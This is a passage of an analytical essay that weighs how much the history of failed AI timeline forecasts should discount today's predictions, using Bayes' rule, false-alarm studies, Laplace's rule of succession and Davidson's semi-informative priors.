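Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 25 of them expect human-level AI within 20 years. An optimist is five times as likely as anyone else to end up in the record. If each of the other 75 has a 2% chance of being quoted, each optimist has a 10% chance, and the expected numbers are:

- optimists quoted: 25 × 0.10 = 2.5
- others quoted: 75 × 0.02 = 1.5
- optimists' share of the record: 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5%

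The optimists' share of the record doesn't depend on the 2%, because doubling that figure would double both groups. Optimists would make up most of the record even though three-quarters of the field's researchers are cautious. If optimists were only twice as likely as cautious researchers to be quoted, their share would be 40%, and if they were ten times as likely, it would be 77%.

The factor of five is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. But a factor that large could arise without a strong bias at any one stage. If speaking, printing, collecting and quoting each favoured optimists by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor would be about five (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). The starting figure of 25 is close to the 27% in the 1972 poll.

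Suppose the 20 years pass without human-level AI and the other 75 researchers' dates are still in the future. Then 62.5% of the remembered forecasts have failed, but only 25% of all the forecasts researchers held. Treating the remembered forecasts as representative of the whole field would overstate its failure rate by a factor of 2.5. Correcting for this does not improve the optimists' record, because all 25 were wrong whether or not anyone quoted them.

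### Leaders who were optimists

A sceptic can add that the remembered optimists included Simon, Minsky and McCarthy, who led the field and competed for its money, so they were not a random 25 out of 100. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. A funder at the time would have listened to McCarthy rather than to the median respondent in a poll. The greater caution of less prominent researchers hardly matters if the question is how far to trust prominent ones who say that human-level AI is near.

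This is a good answer, and it doesn't need premise 2, because a sceptic who limits the claim to the field's leading enthusiasts doesn't need a fair sample of everyone else. But the claim then rests on a handful of people, and other eminent scientists disagreed with them. Shannon also attended the Dartmouth conference, and Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would one day be able to read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

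Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes it hard to be sure of this. Still, a careful funder could have found the cautious views, so the early record is a better argument against relying on a few famous enthusiasts than against relying on experts in general.

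The point about funding is harder to assess, because Muehlhauser did not study how budgets followed the forecasts. The best testimony he quotes is from Patrick Winston, who said in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If he is right, the need for money shaped the forecasts at least as much as the reverse. That is a reason to discount what researchers say when they are asking for money, including now. It also makes their public statements from those years a poor guide to what they privately expected.

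## How far false alarms should lower belief in the next warning

According to Premise 4, the failure rate of past forecasts is a guide to the next one. We can grant the sceptic, for now, that a fair collection of old forecasts all turned out wrong, and that today's short timelines belong with them. We can then use probability theory to calculate how much to lower our belief in the next forecast. The answer depends both on how often forecasters have been wrong and on what they would have said if human-level AI really had been close.

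### What a warning adds

A forecast that human-level AI is near is a kind of warning, whether or not the forecaster welcomes the prospect. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of a warning. It starts from the prior, which is the probability one would give the event without the warning. The update depends on how much likelier the warning is if the event is coming than if it is not:

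*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the event is coming ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

Suppose human-level AI has a 10% prior chance of arriving in a given period, and that forecasters would announce it 90% of the time if it were coming. In 1,000 such periods, AI would arrive in 100, and forecasters would have announced 90 of those arrivals. The number of warnings in the other 900 periods depends on the false alarm rate.

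| False alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Chance of arrival, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 90 ÷ 270 = 33% |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 90 ÷ 630 = 14% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |

A bad record therefore matters a good deal, since moving from the first row to the second lowers the listener's belief by 19 percentage points. The third row shows the largest discount a bad record can justify. There the forecasters warn equally often whether or not AI is coming, so a warning carries no information and belief returns to the prior. Similarly, a smoke detector that beeps all day doesn't help anyone find a fire, but its beeping isn't evidence that the house is safe. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance before hearing from any forecaster should still give it 10% after deciding to ignore them all.

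The false alarm rate is different from the share of forecasts that have failed, which has to be 100% until human-level AI exists. A field that warned once in seventy years and a field that warned every year could both have been wrong every time. But if each year counts as one occasion, the first field has a false alarm rate of about 1.4% and the second has a rate of 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, the first field's next warning would raise a 10% prior to nearly 88%, while the second field's would not raise it at all.

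The 1972 poll of computer scientists comes closer to giving a real false alarm rate, because it also recorded the people who gave no warning. If we treat a randomly chosen respondent as the warning system, its false alarm rate is 27%, the share who expected human-level machines within twenty years, and a warning would raise a 10% prior to 27% as well. This calculation still assumes that 90% of respondents would have given a warning before a real arrival. Both sides of the dispute have to guess that figure, because nobody has yet seen what researchers say shortly before human-level AI arrives.

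In a field of thousands, somebody will predict human-level AI within ten years whether or not it is near, so one confident forecast is almost no evidence that it is. A change in what most of the field expects is more informative.

### When a warning can count against the event

A warning should lower belief below the prior only if warnings are less common when the event is near than when it is not. If forecasters gave a warning 30% of the time before a real arrival and 60% of the time otherwise, hearing one would lower a 10% prior to about 5%.

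Warnings could become less common as human-level AI gets closer. A company about to build it might go quiet to protect its lead, or years of ridicule might have silenced the people best placed to notice. Patrick Winston's remark about funding suggests another possibility. If researchers exaggerate most when money is scarce, and money is scarce when progress is slow, then bold forecasts will be most common when the goal is furthest away. That may describe 1982, but money is not scarce in the present boom. The heads of three leading companies were also predicting AGI in public in 2025, which does not look like secrecy. These mechanisms are conjectures, and a sceptic needs evidence for at least one of them to justify lowering belief below the prior.

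A second exception is that the prior may itself depend on expert testimony. Few people form a view about AI without first absorbing some experts' opinions. If half of someone's 10% prior came from trusting the same forecasters, learning that they are unreliable should remove that half too. The ordinary discount on testimony applies even when the person has forgotten hearing it.

The years without human-level AI are also evidence, and would be even if nobody had ever made a forecast. The next section works out how strong that evidence is.

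### Ten misses with one cause

Suppose a listener thinks the forecasters are equally likely to be careful, with a false alarm rate of 20%, or trigger-happy, with a rate of 60%. The average rate is then 40%, and a warning raises the listener's 10% prior to 20%. Trigger-happy forecasters are three times as likely as careful ones to raise a false alarm, so the first false alarm moves the odds to 3 to 1 that the forecasters are trigger-happy. After ten *independent* false alarms the odds are 59,049 to 1, and the next warning raises the 10% prior only to 14%.

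If all ten false alarms came from one shared mistake, the last nine add no evidence beyond the first. The odds stay at 3 to 1, the average false alarm rate is 50%, and the next warning still raises the prior to 17%.

The famous early misses lie somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer to the second. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy had all been at Dartmouth and drew on the same early successes. If one of them committed the "first-step fallacy", the others could easily have done so too. Good's guesses of 1959, 1962 and 1970 were successive versions of one opinion.

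Quiet periods should count in the forecasters' favour. On the numbers above, careful forecasters stay silent 80% of the time when nothing is coming and trigger-happy ones only 40%, so each such silence halves the odds that the forecasters are trigger-happy. A list of failed predictions omits these silences, so the quiet years from 1971 to 1992 barely affect it, though they should count somewhat in the field's favour.

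Believers in short timelines face the same problem when they cite one another. Under a standard formula for averages, *n* forecasts whose errors all correlate at *r* hold as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts count as about 1.8 independent ones. Someone who shortened their timelines because of the same METR estimate that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast does not provide independent evidence.

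### Coffee, war and other false prophecies

Much public argument about AI omits this arithmetic. In a 2024 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compared this to reasoning that because somebody was once wrong to think halibut weren't fish, AI must be a fish. The coffee argument is about whether AI is dangerous, not when it will arrive, but the inference from old false predictions to a new one is the same.

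Alexander tried several ways to make the argument work. One false alarm proves that alarms can be false, but that refutes only people who claim to be certain. The coffee story might instead remind listeners of many false alarms. In that case the speaker also has to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and Alexander doubted that anyone had counted them. Or the story might be one small piece of evidence among many, as "Russia has good tanks" is a small piece of evidence about who will win a war. But an example chosen by someone who was looking for false alarms shows only that at least one exists.

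Alexander admitted that his own side argues this way. He had once liked a story that the AI researcher Stuart Russell tells, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. As an argument that superintelligence is possible, this has the same form as the coffee story. (Coffee is also a poor example of a foolish fear. Rulers worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that they did help to.)

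The sceptic's strongest reply is to point to a standing human habit of predicting disaster instead of a single example. *On AI Doom* accepts that if every generation had predicted armageddon, and had argued for it well, it would be rational to disregard most of what the present generation fears. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. A habit that produces alarming predictions in all circumstances has a false alarm rate as high as its rate of true warnings, as in the bottom row of the table, so another such prediction is not evidence of danger. If the habit is real, this argument also avoids the charge of cherry-picking.

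Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists false alarms that could support discounting the next warning. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later announced that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. All three men were eminent and had reasons for their warnings.

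How regularly people have issued such warnings is a question of fact. *On AI Doom* dates scientifically serious fears of human extinction only from the invention of nuclear weapons, which leaves a short list, and the choice of which past warnings to count needs a separate section. Some warnings may also have failed because people listened, a possibility one commenter raises under *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post about false alarms. This may be true of fears of nuclear war, but it doesn't explain the missed dates for human-level AI, such as 1978, because nobody prevented its arrival by taking Good's advice.

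Even if the habit of raising alarms were perfectly constant, the reply would justify only ignoring the alarm. The coffeepocalypse argument goes further and concludes that the feared thing will not happen, which no false alarm rate supports.

Some warnings are wrongly counted as failures. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), which carries Alexander's essays, describes a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, so the patient stops listening, and 1,000 milligrams is fatal. If the fatal dose was equally likely to be any of the four, the risk rose with each dose, from 25% to 33%, 50% and then 100%, while the doctor's record seemed to get worse.

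People who accuse AI forecasters of crying wolf often fail to distinguish such cautions from predictions. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a campaign critical of AI, groups old warnings about AI with Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and writes that none of it has come true. One of the article's main targets is an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. That estimate has not failed after a few weeks, and if the decade passes safely, the outcome will be the one Hubinger considered 90% likely. The same defence applies to McCarthy's "five to 500 years", but not to most of the people in the earlier sections, such as Simon, Minsky and Musk, who said that something *would* happen by a given date.

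### Checking the evidence instead of the person

So far the listener has had only the forecaster's word to go on. The villagers in the fable were in the same position until they looked at the sheep. Once they could see a wolf, the boy's past lies would no longer have mattered.

Australian magpies seem to draw the same distinction. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played the birds eight alarm calls in a row. With no snake present, the magpies were vigilant 59% of the time after the first call and 9% after the eighth. With a snake present, the figures were 72% and 56%, a fall too small to distinguish from chance.

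Suppose a forecaster's date rests entirely on a published trend, and a reader has looked at the trend and judged correctly what it implies. The reader then learns nothing more about the date from the fact that the forecaster believes it, or from the fact that Minsky was wrong in 1967. Statisticians say that the evidence "screens off" the testimony.

Able people studied the evidence of their own time carefully and misjudged it, and a reader today may be doing the same. Suppose the published evidence would look this convincing 90% of the time if human-level AI were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. Taken at face value, it raises a 10% prior to 33%. Some chance that the reader is repeating the earlier mistake lowers that estimate, because the evidence would then look equally convincing either way.

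- With a 1-in-10 chance of the mistake, belief is 27%.
- With a 1-in-3 chance, it is 19%.

Inspecting a forecast's reasoning can still leave grounds for a discount, but the sceptic then has to argue about how likely that reasoning is to contain a specific error, rather than how often other people were wrong. A sceptic who can name the error and find it in a current forecast can justify a large discount. If the sceptic can only say that experts have been wrong before, the 1-in-10 figure seems more accurate to me than the 1-in-3, though neither is a measurement.

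Some discount is also still justified because readers rarely see all the evidence. Forecasters choose what to publish, and the companies keep some of what they know private. Jones fairly criticizes journalists for repeating the percentages and seldom asking what they are based on.

### Waiting for a clear sign

Checking the evidence would be easier if everyone agreed in advance on a sign that human-level AI was close. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that such a sign may never come. *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces a passage in which he says that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm's use is social, since it lets people leave the building without fear of embarrassment. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which students who were alone in a room with signs of fire responded 75%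 of the time, and he thinks people hesitate in company because they don't want to look foolish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there will be no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. He writes that important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, even to scientists in the field. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for agreement that AGI is near will, at best, act too late to help much.

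If he is right about the history, reassurance from experts is weak evidence that AGI is distant. Suppose most experts would call AGI distant 80% of the time when it was five years off, and 95% of the time when it was not. Hearing them say so would lower a 10% belief that it is five years off only to about 9%. But the weakness of their reassurance is no reason to raise the 10%. One reader replied to the essay that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. A technology can attract false warnings for decades and still surprise most experts when it comes. In that case, neither the warnings nor the reassurances deserve much weight.

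The record since 2017 fits the narrower claim about agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go and creating art. AI has achieved them, but most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disagreed and proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. A critic in *New article from Oren Etzioni* replies that canaries help only if they occur well before AGI.

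People who believe in short timelines can also name a sign that would count against their view. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that people alarmed about AI should become less alarmed if 2028 feels basically like the time when it was written. The writer admits to not knowing how to define that precisely, and expects that without a definition, people in 2028 will merely find that timelines are a little longer and AGI is still just around the corner.

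### How people respond to false alarms

Tornado warnings offer a better record than AI predictions do, because tornadoes do arrive. Meteorologists usually report the false alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, which differs from the false alarm rate in Bayes' rule. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different ratios, using a statistical model of casualties from 1986 to 2004 that held other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The paper also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4–11%.

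The likely explanation is that people who have sat through many false warnings stop taking shelter. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But casualty figures do not record what people were thinking, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a study of residents of the south-eastern states, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real figure, and those who thought it was higher were more likely to take shelter.

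*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a more controlled laboratory experiment, in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. The full design is in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The participants were 388 psychology students, 354 of whom remained in the analysis, and each played through 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer aid advised salting when the chance of a freeze reached a threshold, which LeClerc varied. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published counts.

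| Chance of freezing that triggered advice | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The advice that cost the least to follow was wrong 64% of the time, and the advice with the fewest false alarms cost the most. People found this hard to accept. In an earlier version of the task with a similar rule, participants abandoned the aid after following it for an average of three nights.

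False alarms did some harm in the main experiment. Participants with the 10% trigger trusted the forecasts least and made the worst decisions. Those who saw no probabilities made choices with an expected cost of $1,084 a night, the same as a comparison group given no advice. The excess alarms had made the advice useless but not harmful, roughly as one would expect from Bayes' rule. Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% did not significantly change people's decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability of a freeze alongside the 20% advice worked better. It cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 and made people more likely to follow the advice.

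The students who decided whether to salt imaginary roads got feedback every night, and people forecasting human-level AI will never get feedback like that. The finding about probabilities still seems relevant, because a listener who was told "30% by 2030" has much less reason to feel cheated if AI doesn't arrive by then than one who was told "2030".

### Acting on a lower belief

Discounting a warning should change a decision only if it moves belief across the threshold for acting. In the road-salting task, salting is worthwhile when the chance of a freeze exceeds the cost of salt divided by the loss it prevents, here $1,000 ÷ $5,000, or 20%. If a warning about AI had the same ratio of cost to loss, the discount in the first table would change the decision, because it lowers belief from 33% to 14%. If the loss were a hundred times the cost, the threshold would be 1% and the discount would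 not change the decision. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* makes the same point with sheep. When losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack.

A commenter on that post objects that the shepherd's neighbours are the ones who have to come running. For them a wolf may be only ten times as bad as a wasted trip, so they will reasonably stop coming long before the shepherd stops calling. Disputes about AI are similar, since the people who sound the alarm often would not bear the burden of responding.

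The rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. Nobody knows how much loss most preparations for human-level AI would prevent, and their costs differ greatly. A 14% probability might be too low to justify halting an industry but ample for funding research or drawing up emergency plans. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* agrees that many people overestimate how near AGI is, but still thinks a 10% chance is "more than enough" to justify such work.

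Officials who issue volcano warnings face this choice with lives at stake. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recounts that the authorities evacuated people around La Soufrière, in Guadeloupe, in 1976, and the feared eruption did not follow. Later assessments judged the evacuation justified. The failure to give adequate warning at Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, in 1985 has drawn criticism ever since.

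## What seventy years without human-level AI imply by themselves

The past seventy years provide two kinds of evidence that people often confuse. Forecasters predicted when human-level AI would arrive and were wrong, which is evidence about forecasters. Researchers also tried all that time to build it and did not succeed, which is evidence about how hard it is to build. The second kind of evidence would be just as strong if Good, Minsky and Simon had never shared their guesses. If nobody had worked on the problem after they published, their judgement would look just as poor, but we could infer very little about the difficulty of human-level AI from its absence.

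### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. For AI, a trial can be a year of research, and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Multiplying these chances together for the next *m* years cancels most of the terms and leaves a simple result:

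*chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)*

Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 gives 70 failures by the end of 2026, so the chance of human-level AI within ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Counting from 2012, around the start of the current neural network boom, gives 14 failures and a chance of 10 ÷ 25, or 40%.

Davidson (2021) gives a good test for choosing between such dates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The count should start at a time before which failure is little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. This supports starting in 2012 if only large neural networks could ever have worked, because the 56 years of failure before then would be little evidence about them. But people usually pick 2012 because progress sped up then, which is evidence about the state of the field that the calculation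 is supposed to leave out.

The 40% also looks much less credible given what the rule would have predicted at the start. With no failures to count, the chance of success within ten years is 10 ÷ 11, so a count started in 2012 would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI by 2022. A count started in 1956 would have given the same 91% for 1966, but the seventy failures since then have removed most of that initial optimism from its estimate. The fourteen failures since 2012 are too few to do the same.

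### How long is a trial?

The history of AI gives us no reason to treat each year, rather than each month or decade, as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because they started with different priors. Before looking at any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 9%.

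Sevilla and Erdil fix this by treating time as continuous. If an event has not happened in *T* years of watching, the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*), whatever the unit of time. Both seismologists would then say 50%.

For AI since 1956, the repaired rule gives a ten-year chance of 12.5%, almost the same as before, because the choice of unit matters little when the record is long. The starting date still matters just as much. The repaired rule always gives the event a 50% chance of happening within another *T* years, which means by 2096 if the count starts in 1956 and by 2040 if it starts in 2012. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the period of observation has been short, which fairly describes the 2012 count.

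Davidson distrusts the idea that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A person who applied it to a building finished a month ago would expect the building to stand for only about another month. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* replies that this would be a reasonable mistake for someone who had never seen another building. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether we have so little to compare AI with, since scientists have finished other ambitious projects and very few of them took a year.

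### Starting from other projects

Davidson's report therefore replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success in the first year with an estimate drawn from other projects. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calls the resulting estimate a semi-informative prior because it uses some background knowledge but nothing about how AI systems work or what they can do.

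He used four comparisons to set the chance of success in the first year:

| Comparison | Reasoning | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a conservative reading, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | If there were ten, it would be surprising for even one to succeed every twenty years | Below 1 in 100 |
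| Developments that transformed work and society | History offers perhaps two | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Historically, an open conjecture had about this chance of a solution in any year | About 1 in 170 |

He thinks the first comparison is the most informative and the last is the least informative, and he describes all four arguments as fairly weak. His preferred range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

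The answer depends mostly on this number. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N*, then under Davidson's usual assumption about how quickly failure should lower the estimate, the ten-year chance after *n* failed years is 10 ÷ (*N* + *n* + 9). The table applies this formula to 1956 and to the end of 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
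| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower the forecast of someone who expected success almost at once, but they lower the ten-year chance by less than one percentage point for someone who began at 1 in 300. A project with even odds of finishing within about 300 years will probably still be unfinished after 70. The second person's ten-year chance is low almost entirely because of what they would have believed in 1956. Restarting the count in 2012 would raise it only to 3.1%, so the starting date hardly matters here, although it made a large difference under Laplace's rule.

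Counting failed years from a very early date also lowers the estimate less than one might think, because technology changed slowly for most of history. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, counting every year equally would make success look hopeless. When Davidson instead weighted each year by a measure of technological progress, everything before 1956 came to about 139 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, this lowered his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1%.

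Laplace's prior also has a strange effect on beliefs about whether AGI is possible at all. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that it was impossible. Under Laplace's prior, seventy years of failure should have raised that to about 95%. If they had instead started with a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 300, it should have risen only to 24%. Davidson considers increases as large as the first a strong reason to reject any first-year chance above 1 in 20.

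His central value can still seem too low. If we took the 75-year median of the eleven successful projects at face value, the first-year chance would be about 1 in 76 and the ten-year chance now would be 6.5%. That is more than double the 2.6% from his central value, but still far below even odds.

### When most of the trying is recent

Only a handful of people did AI research in 1960, so it seems odd to give that year the same weight as 2020. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades before Davidson wrote. If research effort has always grown at that rate, the cumulative total doubles roughly every seven years, and about half of all AI research was done in the last seven. If each researcher-year counts as one trial and the growth continues, Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

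Davidson rejects that way of counting because it ignores diminishing returns. It would also leave people equally hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure, as long as the field kept growing. Instead, he counts each 1% increase in the total amount of research as a trial. A field that grows steadily then gets the same number of trials every year, so recent years count no more than earlier ones.

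The fast growth of AI research still raises the estimate, because American research as a whole grew by only about 4.3% a year. A year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raised Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

He also counted trials by computing power, with one trial for each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. To compare computation with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given image-recognition score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency. The total amount of research had roughly doubled over that period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gave a 2036 estimate of 7% if the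 largest training run cost $100 million by that year, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Adding rough estimates based on the brain and on evolution brought his central figure for this method to 15%.

Davidson's overall estimate gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central figure was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he considered 1% to 18% plausible. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period. Davidson also calculated that his central figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The lower figure is the better starting point now, although it still relies on his 2021 forecasts of how research and computing would grow.

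A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* drew a bolder conclusion from growth, that we should expect to be near the arrival of AI. If the number of people interested in the timing of AI keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, the median such person lives only one doubling before then. But someone using this argument in 1985 would also have concluded that AI was one doubling away.

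### A goal reached by accumulation

The framework assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. That can't be literally true of AI, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Researchers had to invent many things first, and the chance of success should have risen as they did. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report published by Epoch AI, argued that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and called the method useless.

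The part of this complaint about the first trial has a fairly good answer. Under Davidson's usual assumption, a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 years of effort. Anyone who objects to estimating the first-year chance can instead estimate how many years of effort would give even odds.

To account for accumulating progress, Davidson tried different models, in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. His estimate for 2036, counting by calendar years, rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These models assign less probability to the early decades, when success was never realistic, and more to later ones, including ours.

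A sceptic can use the same idea to argue for the opposite conclusion by claiming to know that several achievements are still missing. If one achievement has resisted 64 years of work, Laplace's rule gives it a 20% chance in the next 16. The chance of getting two such achievements is then 4%, and the chance of getting three is 0.8%. Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the achievements are independent. As Davidson points out, the calculation would give the same 0.8% if researchers had already completed 997 achievements out of 1,000, because the 997 don't enter into it. A sceptic who relies on it has to say which achievements are missing and why progress on one would not help with the others. Both are questions about current AI that the number of years since 1956 doesn't settle.

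### Where evidence about AI systems takes over

Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out what AI can do, and he lists this among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high. AI systems were then nowhere near human performance at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, which someone isolated since 1956 wouldn't know. By 2026, according to Todd's review of recent forecasts, AI had solved famous mathematical problems. The omission could now make the figures too low, depending on how much AI still can't do and how fast that gap is closing.

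Laplace's example shows why such evidence should usually take precedence. He used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that the sun would rise again. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes, we now understand the physics of the sun, so we no longer have to treat every possible rate of sunrise as equally likely.

Laplace's rule can be tested on mathematical conjectures, since some of them do get solved. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* applies it to unsolved conjectures, with checks after three, five and ten years. Its author plans to become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields if the number of solutions falls outside the predicted 99% range. The rule cannot predict a sudden wave of solutions by AI, because its only input is how long each problem has been open.

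Davidson says his method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the dispute about short timelines is over whether anyone can measure the distance to human-level AI that way. People who think the current measures mean little should give a prior of this kind a lot of weight, while those who trust the measures can use it mainly to judge how strong the evidence from them needs to be.

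By Bayes' rule, getting from 4.6% to even odds takes evidence from current systems that is about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Starting from Laplace's 12%, a factor of about seven is enough. Evidence that we would see 90% of the time if AGI were coming and 20% of the time if it were not has a factor of only 4.5, and would raise 4.6% to about 18%. A system that could already do most of a scientist's job might well provide a factor of 21, because it would be unlikely to exist if AGI were still decades away. A steady rise in test scores probably would not, unless the tests measured most of what AGI requires.

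Davidson concludes that, as of 2020, the failure to build AGI could not by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who said 1% was relying mainly on a belief that AGI would take many centuries, and needed other reasons for that belief. Whatever the starting estimate, it already accounts for 1978 and 1994 passing without human-level AI. Good's missed dates justify a further discount only if they are evidence about forecasters.

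## Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new case, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Premise 3 is that today's short timelines belong in the same class as the failed forecasts of the past, but they also belong in many other classes. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, for example, is a dated forecast of human-level AI, a forecast about computing, a forecast based partly on measured trends, and the work of people whose earlier forecasts we can check. Different classes have different base rates, so the choice of class can decide whether the discount is large, small or even negative.

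### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn gave this example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is English and has consumption. Both figures apply to him, but one is a reason to go and the other is a reason to stay away.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A base rate is the probability of an outcome given membership of a class. The rules of probability require the rate for a large class to be the weighted average of the rates for the groups that make it up, but they don't determine which class to use for John Smith. If we used everything we know about him, the class would contain only him and have no record. Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't remove the problem, because we still have to decide which frequencies to base our beliefs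 on.

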